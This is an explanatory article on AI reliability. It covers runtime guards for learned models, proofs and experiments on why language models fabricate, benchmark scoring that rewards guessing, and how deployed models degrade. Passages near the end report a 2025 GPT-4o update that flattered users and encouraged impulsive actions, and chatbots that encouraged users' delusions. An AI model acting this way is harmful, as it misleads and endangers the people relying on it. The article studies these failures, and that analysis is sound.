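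For conventional computer systems that control dangerous machinery, engineers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this target, so they also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can yet understand a learned model that well, so they put little trust in the model and try to make the whole system safe even when the model is wrong. Engineers have treated bought-in software of uncertain origin similarly.

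Their main tool is a runtime monitor, or guard, which checks the model's actions while the system is running. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. A short conventional program can do this calculation continuously and brake whenever the gap ahead gets too small, whatever the model outputs. Engineers can check such a program far more thoroughly than a model with billions of parameters.

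Bloomfield and Rushby add diversity and defence in depth. Diversity means using components that work in different ways, so they are less likely to fail together. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection. If a model makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 demands and a guard misses one in 1,000 of those choices, the combined system fails once in a million demands. But if fog impairs both the model and the guard, the guard might miss one in ten of the dangerous choices, and the system would fail once in 10,000 demands.

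The hardest part is perception. The braking program needs to know how far away the next obstacle is, and in a driverless car that information usually comes from a learned model. In Waymo's freeway incidents, a simple rule against entering closed lanes could have stopped a car that recognised the closure but entered to avoid another hazard, but not a car that failed to recognise the closure. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting each system to narrowly defined conditions, and using guards that contain some AI, with simpler guards monitoring them.

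For many other uses, nobody knows how to write a guard as simple as a limit on how much money the bank's model can move. No short program can check whether a summary of a contract is accurate, for example. Requiring assurance for such uses may amount to banning them. A ban would do harm if people do the job worse than the model, and human drivers would not meet the one-in-a-million standard per mile either.

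### Products that do not work

A demand for evidence also helps with a more basic problem, which is that people assume a product does what its seller claims. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people who debate AI policy do this too often, and then move straight to whether a use is fair or ethical. The paper opens with people who suffered because a system did not work, including a man whom Michigan's automated system wrongly flagged for unemployment-benefit fraud.

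Raji and colleagues sort such failures by origin. Some developers attempt an impossible task, such as identifying criminals from their faces. Others make mistakes in design or construction, or release a product that breaks down under real conditions. Some sellers exaggerate or invent what a product can do. Raji and colleagues want policymakers to ask whether a product works before asking how to use it responsibly.

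This is also a problem for the other views. A falling error rate on a vendor's own test means little if the test doesn't measure the task. Planning for failure makes sense only if the system usually works, and a phone line or staged release wouldn't make it sensible to look for criminals by their faces. Waymo's cars clearly work most of the time, so they are a poor guide to products whose makers publish no comparable data.

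### What the rivals concede

Supporters of both views accept part of the case for assuming failure. People who want to reduce errors don't expect them to reach zero. Waymo, for example, has remote staff who can help its cars in confusing situations, and it takes the cars off freeways when something goes wrong. But these people reject the idea that inevitable failure is itself a reason to hold a system back. Perrow, in his normal accident theory, sometimes recommends abandoning the machine, which could lead to more deaths if people fail more often at the same job.

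Bloomfield and Rushby concede more, since their design assumes the model will fail. They also accept Perrow's point that components can together cause an accident even when each works correctly. But they don't think planning to recover is enough where the harm would be irreversible, and they wouldn't accept a fallback without good reasons to believe it will work often enough.

The two views overlap in practice. Waymo says it prepares a safety case before each software release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. It also says that its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether the cars are "safe enough". So Waymo, whose record best supports the first view, accepts at least in principle that it needs a justification before release. Bloomfield and Rushby would still ask how strong that justification is, and the closed lanes suggest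 that it was too weak for freeways.

### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a company may impose on road workers while it learns. But much of it depends on five questions that evidence can help answer.

- Will language models always fabricate? Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argue that they need not, because a model can decline to answer. If developers can make fabrication very rare, permanent and expensive checks on every answer will be hard to justify.
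- Does good performance last? Waymo pools miles from many software versions and several years, which is a sensible guide to next year only if the cars and the roads don't change too much. A safety case can go out of date in the same way.
- Can anyone foresee which cases will fail? Waymo could keep its cars off freeways because the failures happened in a recognisable place. If the bank could recognise payments like the nurse's beforehand, it could send them to a person and let the model handle the rest.
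- Can testing show that failures are rare? Supporting a claim of one failure in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, even under favourable assumptions. Where that is out of reach, people who require proof must find other evidence or refuse the system.
- Do checks catch the errors that get through? Planning for failure and surrounding a model with guards both depend on this. If a second model or a tired reviewer tends to miss the same cases as the first model, adding them makes a system look safer than it is.

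## Must a language model make things up?

Today's language models fabricate much less than early ones did, but they still do it. If developers can prevent fabrication, customers and regulators can reasonably demand that they do. Mathematicians have proved that a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained further to become a chatbot, must fabricate at a certain rate. They have proved much less about the finished chatbot.

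### Facts missing from the training text

Suppose someone collects 10,000 sentences from the web, each giving one person's birthday. In this sample, 400 famous people appear 20 times each, and another 2,000 people appear once each. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the chance that the next such sentence will be about somebody new. Alan Turing found a good way to estimate this chance from the sample alone, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The estimate is the number of people who appear exactly once divided by the number of sentences, or 2,000/10,000 = 20%.

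We can see why this works by removing one sentence. It would be news to somebody who had read the other 9,999 only if its person appears nowhere else, which is true of 2,000 of the 10,000 sentences. If each new sentence is about person *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected missing mass after *N* sentences is Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*N*. The expected value of Turing's estimate is Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*N*−1), which is almost the same.

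The 20% is a share of sentences. As a share of people it would be much higher, because 2,000 of the 2,400 people in the sample, or 83%, appear only once.

### Why a good predictor fabricates

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. They assumed ideal conditions, in which the training text contains no falsehoods and the model writes without a prompt. They considered only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. What a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday is one example.

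Their reasoning also applies to the birthdays. About a fifth of real birthday sentences concern people who are not in the training text. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur, so it must give about a fifth of its probability to birthdays that are not in that text. For each of these people, only one of the 365 possible dates is right, and the model has no way to identify it, so nearly all of that fifth goes to false statements.

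Their simplest result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

fabrication rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *M* is the share of the *n* training facts that appear exactly once, *F* is the number of true facts of this kind, and *H* is the number of plausible falsehoods. For lunches, *H* is so much larger than *F* that the third term is negligible, and with a million training facts the last term is only 0.007. But for birthdays, *F*/*H* is 1/364, so the third term is 0.82 and the result is useless. The formula also assumes that all unseen candidate facts are, on average, equally likely to be true.

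The result does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules. It also barely applies to the titles of books and articles, because publishers, libraries and authors' web pages mention each title several times. Language models have still been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why this must happen, and suggest that the models may have had too little capacity to store every title.

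### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to errors of any kind, and to models that answer prompts and can abstain. Their idea is that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- *V* is the set of plausible texts that are valid, and *E* is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in them.
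- err is the probability that the model generates a text from *E*.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on a test that asks "Is it valid?" Half the test items come from the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, and half are random picks from *E*. The model's answer counts as "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as "error" otherwise.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the 1/|*E*| threshold and the share of real text that they make up.

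The proof considers the two possible mistakes on the test separately. Each error that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|. Such mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Suppose the valid texts that the model rejects make up a share *r* of real text, and so *r*/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model gives all texts below the threshold, valid or not, a total probability of at least *r* − δ. At most |*V*| of them are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the valid ones account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The model therefore gives errors the remaining probability, which is at least *r* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

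Suppose a model must name the birthday of one person it has never read about, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the right date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

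Suppose the model always answers "I don't know", although its training text always gives a date. It never makes an error. But it gives probability 1 to an answer that never appears in the real text, so δ is 1 and the right-hand side of the inequality falls below zero. A model can therefore avoid fabrication completely if δ is allowed to be large.

Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up a share *a* of real text, while the model gives them a total probability *b*. Multiply the probabilities of those texts by a factor *s*, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. The cross-entropy loss changes by −*a* ln *s* + ln(1 − *b* + *bs*). The slope of this expression at *s* = 1 is *b* − *a*, and δ is its absolute value. So if δ is not zero, a small change in *s* would lower the loss, and a model flexible enough to make that change should finish pretraining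 with δ close to zero.

A chatbot that rarely fabricates must therefore be badly calibrated in this sense, since it declines to answer where ordinary text would contain a date. It can still report its confidence accurately, which is a different kind of calibration. This is consistent with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that recent models are better calibrated about their own success.

### The birthday bound

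For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the inequality into a bound that uses the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. For birthdays, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The bound includes a 2 because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. The bound is lower for smaller collections of facts. In this example, with δ at zero, it is 7.7% for a million training examples, 18.0% for 100 million and 19.3% for ten billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate can be very close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much.

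The bound assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. A chatbot whose users mostly ask about private individuals would do worse. The capitals of countries appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is practically zero and the bound doesn't imply that a model must get them wrong.

Models also make errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word based only on the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of" both times. Those words don't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

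### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with models simple enough to train thousands of them. Each model generated each word from the previous word alone, and learned from 10,000 statements about films that gave the actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As Miao and Kearns raised the share of facts that appeared only once from 0 to 100%, the fabrication rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have fabricated about twice as much, but the models became less calibrated as that share rose.

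If miscalibration permits less fabrication, deliberately miscalibrating a model might help. Miao and Kearns trained T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies, about 28% of which appeared only once. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times, which made the model overconfident about them. Fabrication fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

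The remedy depends on timing. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, only early repetition reduced fabrication, by 8 to 10%, and late repetition increased it. All of the models tested are tiny by current standards. The journal lists the paper's reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", evidently Kalai and Vempala themselves. The experiments support the direction of the effect, but Miao and Kearns found that its size varied too much between models for the bound to be used as a forecast.

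Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that giving up calibration alone does not let a model avoid fabrication if it keeps producing statements that were not in its training data. Suppose only one in 365 of the unseen statements is true, and the model can't tell which. Their theorem then implies that, with 95% probability, at least 94.5% of the model's new statements are false. More training data does not help as long as the model keeps making statements about things it has not seen.

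The theorem assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. It therefore doesn't apply to a model that has learned to add, which can correctly state sums it has never seen. For arbitrary facts, though, it shows that a model can avoid making things up only through a particular kind of miscalibration, in which it stops guessing and either repeats what it has read or abstains.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

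Developers make some use of the later stages of training to teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they don't go far enough because of how the industry grades models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's guess has probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher unless *q* is zero. On 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, random guessing would earn about ten points and produce about 3,640 wrong answers.

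The 2025 paper examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors. Developers use such scores to help choose training data, methods and finished models, so a technique that reduces fabrication can appear to make a model worse.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the Nature version of the paper, tested this on four leading models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

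| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

With GPT-5, the technique removed 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per 100 questions. Most users would probably accept that trade, but in a ranking by accuracy alone, the model's score would fall by seven points.

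### Charging for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. With a penalty *L*, a guess earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average, which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants the model to answer only when it is more than *t* confident should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). This gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the middle one as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds.)

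| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Abstaining scores 0, so a model that is 80% sure should answer under the first two penalties and abstain under the third.

Penalties of this kind are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric" in the Nature version. A model that is given the penalty can adjust to it. Without that information, a model will do badly on tests that reward guessing if it is cautious, and on tests that punish errors if it is bold. They also want open rubrics added to the most popular existing tests, because developers give little attention to separate tests of fabrication.

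In the Nature experiment, open rubrics reversed the incentive. When each question stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, checking whether two answers agreed raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. Even with no penalty, the scores rose by 0.01 or 0.02. In that case the question told the model always to guess, so it picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

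But telling a model the penalty for an error was not enough to make it behave sensibly. Under the rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the extra check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

The experiment shows which tests would reward a developer for reducing fabrication, but not how much less a model would fabricate if its developer trained and selected it with those tests. Open rubrics are also somewhat artificial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely tell a chatbot how much confidence an answer requires. The chatbot usually has to judge this for itself. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does little harm, but a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous.

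### What abstention costs

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli claim that any language model a computer can run must hallucinate, within a formal world where the correct answers are also computable. Kalai and colleagues reply that fabrication is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never fabricates. Kalai and Vempala also deny that their result makes fabrication inevitable, despite titling their paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

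The counterexample is correct, but a chatbot that answers so few questions would not be very useful. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. Classical results already settle the case where a system must answer yes or no to every question. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop, so any system that has to answer all such questions will get some of them wrong.

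Imamura's result concerns systems that may abstain. A formal theory of arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest undecided. If a program always responded, even if only to abstain, was never wrong, and answered yes to every statement the theory proves and no to every statement it refutes, then checking for a yes would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones. Logicians showed long ago that no program can separate them.

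The program must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a refutation. A long enough search would find the answer to any of them, but the program can't always keep searching until it finds one, because on undecided statements the search would never finish. It must abstain on infinitely many statements that have an answer, because engineers could fix a finite number by giving the program a list of the answers.

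This result limits what "just abstain" can achieve, but it has little bearing on birthdays or on most of what people ask chatbots. Imamura points out that it is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate how often real systems fabricate. It also doesn't apply to all of mathematics. A program can correctly answer every question in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

For everyday questions, the number of right answers a model loses by abstaining depends mostly on how well it can identify the questions it would get wrong. A model that abstained on exactly those questions would lose no right answers. The models in the Nature experiment lost between three and 13 per 100 questions, because their two answers sometimes disagreed even when the first was right.

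In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that some of this loss is avoidable. They studied ten small open models and compared how strongly each leaned towards answering or abstaining just before its first word. The models leaned towards answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. A small program trained on signals from inside the models made better decisions and wrongly abstained much less often. The models therefore contained information about what they did not know that they did not fully use.

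Even a very cautious chatbot will probably still make some things up. Kalai and Vempala note that language models commonly give every possible text some probability, including false text. If the probability of false text is tiny, fabrications will be rare, but a chatbot that gives billions of answers a day would still produce some. Web search can supply many missing facts, but not a birthday that nobody has published.

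### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. An October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

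Each of these figures is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not the share of its answers that are false. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, answers six wrongly and abstains on four. Its rate is 60%, but only six of its 96 answers, about 6%, are false. Another model gets 40 right, answers six wrongly and abstains on 54. Its rate is only 10%, but six of its 46 answers, about 13%, are false. GPT-6.2 Astra is very knowledgeable, and only Claude Fable 5.2 gets more of the test's questions right.

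The rate does measure what a model does when it lacks the answer, and it differs between models by more than statistical necessity can explain. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score 60 and 59 on the firm's overall index of ability at their top settings, yet one guesses far more often than the other. Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro guessed on nearly every SimpleQA question that it did not get right. That was a different test, but the contrast with Gemini 4 suggests that Google changed how it trains its models to respond when they don't know the answer.

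Instructions can also greatly change how often a single model abstains or answers wrongly. In the Nature study, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions and gave wrong answers to 21%. When told to guess if unsure, it abstained on 1.5% and gave wrong answers to 77%, though its knowledge had not changed. Its share of right answers rose from 16% to 22%, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could have answered correctly.

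Much of the fabrication in current chatbots therefore results from how developers train and instruct them, and developers could reduce it now if they accepted chatbots that answer fewer questions. A low hallucination rate alone does not show a good balance between answering and abstaining, since a model that always abstains would score 0%. A hospital choosing a chatbot should ask what share of its own staff's questions the chatbot answers, and what share of those answers are false.

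## Why a model that passed its tests gets worse in use

A test result describes one model on one collection of cases, and both can change after the test. A hospital that measures those two shares this year may get different figures next year because its staff have started asking about a new drug or the supplier has replaced the model behind the chatbot.

If the model's parameters stay fixed, only a change in the cases can change its average error. Each case has recorded details *x* and a true outcome *y*, which occur together with probability *P*(*x*, *y*). The average error is the model's error on each combination of *x* and *y*, weighted by *P*(*x*, *y*) and summed. This weight equals *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*|*x*), where *P*(*x*) is how common those details are and *P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of the outcome among cases that share them.

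### New inputs, new relations and new base rates

A change in *P*(*x*), which researchers call covariate shift, means that the model receives a different mix of inputs. Suppose the bank's fraud model is wrong on 1% of domestic payments and 5% of foreign ones. If foreign payments grow from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 1.4% to 2.6%, even though the rate for each kind of payment stays the same. The error rate can rise more when the new inputs are unlike anything in the training data.

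Concept drift is a change in *P*(*y*|*x*), the probability of an outcome *y* given an input *x*. Suppose 1% of night-time petrol payments used to be fraudulent, but the share rises to 20% when thieves start testing stolen cards at petrol pumps. A model trained on the old payments still estimates 1%, and only new examples can correct it.

The base rate, *P*(*y*), is how common the outcome is overall. A warning system might raise an alarm for 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and stay silent for 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). The table shows how its results for 1,000 patients change as the illness becomes rarer.

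| | 10% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for ill patients | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Alarms for healthy patients | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90 of 180 (50%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |

Nurses now answer five false alarms for each real one, up from one, although the code hasn't changed and ill patients look the same as before. The system's overall accuracy is still 90%, so an operator who tracks only accuracy would not notice the problem.

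An alarm multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If 10% of people are ill, it raises the odds from 1:9 to even. If 2% are ill, it raises them only from 1:49 to 9:49. The new base rate has therefore changed *P*(*y*|*x*) as well. This is easier to correct than the petrol-pump problem, because an operator who knows the new base rate can recalculate the probabilities without retraining the model.

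### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Several of these changes can happen at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts still rose from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and since the remaining patients were sicker on average, some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

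Other changes are gradual. *Dyport*, a 2024 benchmark for programs that propose biomedical hypotheses, trained the programs on data up to 2015 and tested them on data from each year from 2016 to 2022. Every program's performance declined gradually.

Recurring changes can mislead an operator who looks at too short a period. People buy more gifts and travel more in December, so a fraud model may do badly then and improve in January without any repair. A bank that retrained its model in January on December's payments would be fitting it to holiday spending that had already ended.

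### When a model alters the data

A model's decisions can also affect the records that its operator later uses to judge it. Suppose a sepsis model raises 100 alarms, and 50 of these patients would have developed sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat the patients early and prevent 20 cases. The records then show 30 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so the model looks less accurate because its alarms helped prevent sepsis. If engineers retrain it on these records, it may learn that patients like those 20 are safe.

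The bank has a different problem. When its model blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether the payment was honest. It sees outcomes only for the payments the model approved, which are not typical of those it blocked. One remedy is to let a small random sample of suspicious payments through and see what happens. The bank can afford to lose some money this way, but a hospital can't ethically withhold treatment from patients to check its alarms.

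Feedback can affect chatbots too, when a developer trains them on users' ratings. If users prefer answers that agree with them, training makes the model more agreeable, and later ratings may then make it look improved.

### How often models decay

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models' accuracy changes over time. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, making 128 pairs. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it on later data, and repeated this from many random starting dates. The researchers had excluded data with abrupt changes, and the model in every pair predicted well at first, but in 91% of the pairs it got worse with age.

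Some models' errors grew slowly. One neural network predicted well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Other models' typical error barely changed, but their errors became more variable, which an average would not show. The errors of some models of flight delays and hospital waits rose and fell over a year, although the data had no obvious seasonal pattern.

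A fixed model's average error can change only if *P*(*x*, *y*) does, so Vela and colleagues can't be entirely right to call this ageing a separate phenomenon from changes in the data. But their results do show that a change too small to alarm anyone can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. The 91% includes slow declines as well as severe ones, and it is not an estimate for AI in general, because 11 of the 32 data sets are share prices and none of the models is a language model.

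Moving a model to a new place can make it worse, just as the passing of time can. In 2018 the American health-records company Epic released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Researchers often judge such models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In tests outside Epic, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions were partly based on what doctors already suspected.

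The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, has done better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025. Each of the four health systems had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The table uses the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

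| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this version largely held up outside them. But a good AUROC did not guarantee useful alarms. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, yet four in five of its alarms there were false because sepsis was rare. At Oregon's sepsis rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been right. The alarm threshold also did not transfer between hospitals. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

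These figures exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, which seems right because results varied so much across four large health systems.

### Updates from the supplier

Many organisations use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier can change the model or the software around it without the customer doing anything, and sometimes without telling the customer.

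In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the accuracy of the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

GPT-4 may not have become much worse at arithmetic. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version usually skipped it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. It called 98.7% of the test numbers composite. Because half of them were prime, it scored about 50%, but it would have scored nearly 100% on a test made up only of composite numbers. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. For a customer whose software depended on the longer answers, accuracy still fell sharply.

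*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025 that used the same model name. In each test, another AI system played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns. In August, harmful behaviour such as encouraging the delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as disagreeing. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The tests covered only 14 conversation topics, and a different team had run the August tests. But the older ChatGPT-4o gave similar results both times, so different testing methods probably do not explain the reversal. The change was an improvement, but anyone still relying on the August results in October would have been wrong about the model.

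A bad change can pass a supplier's tests, as an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o did in 2025. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic: it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a training signal.

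OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. OpenAI had no pre-release test for excessive agreement. The user trial was a weak substitute because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as training, so a model that flattered people could do well in both.

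A product can also get worse while the model's parameters stay the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes that lowered the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In March 2026, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default, to make the tool faster. In internal tests, the results had been only slightly worse on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, but users soon complained, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The other two were a faulty change to how the tool stored data and an instruction to write less.

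Each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Customers who connected their own software directly to the model were unaffected, so one company could have had these problems while another using the same model did not.

### New errors on old cases

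An update that improves a model overall usually still makes some answers worse. Researchers call it a negative flip when the new version gets a case wrong that the old version got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) finds such flips especially likely when engineers teach an image classifier new categories, because the added categories reduce the margin by which the right answer scores above the others on old images.

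In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips, which are questions that one version of a model answers correctly and the next gets wrong, in small open language models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 9.2 points higher than Qwen2 on school mathematics problems, but it failed 45 of the 1,075 problems that Qwen2 had solved. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 but missed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

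Some of those 1,245 answers were probably lucky guesses, since Qwen2.5 got fewer than half of the questions right. The 29% therefore overstates how much knowledge the new version had lost. But the reason a right answer has become wrong matters little to someone who depends on it. A law firm that has checked its chatbot's answers to 200 standard questions should check them all again after an update, even if the new version scores higher on every public test.

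Sheng and Lu also tried using the old version for the 10% of questions that seemed most likely to have flipped. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three cases they report in detail. The gains were limited because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one could answer. Replacing other parts of a system carries a similar risk. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies how replacing the search program that finds documents for a language model can worsen the results of individual searches.

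### Watching for change

The quickest method is to monitor the inputs. The bank can compare today's payments with the training data without knowing which ones were fraudulent. This can reveal covariate shift, but it may miss concept drift, since a night-time petrol payment looks the same before and after thieves start targeting petrol pumps. Vela and colleagues found that some models stayed accurate while their data drifted, so they reject data drift as a trigger for retraining.

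Input monitoring also raises many false alarms. If the bank checks 100 features of its payments every day and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect five a day. With a million payments a day, the checks can also detect real changes that are too small to matter. A rise in the share of foreign payments from 10.0% to 10.1% would be statistically significant but would hardly affect the error rate.

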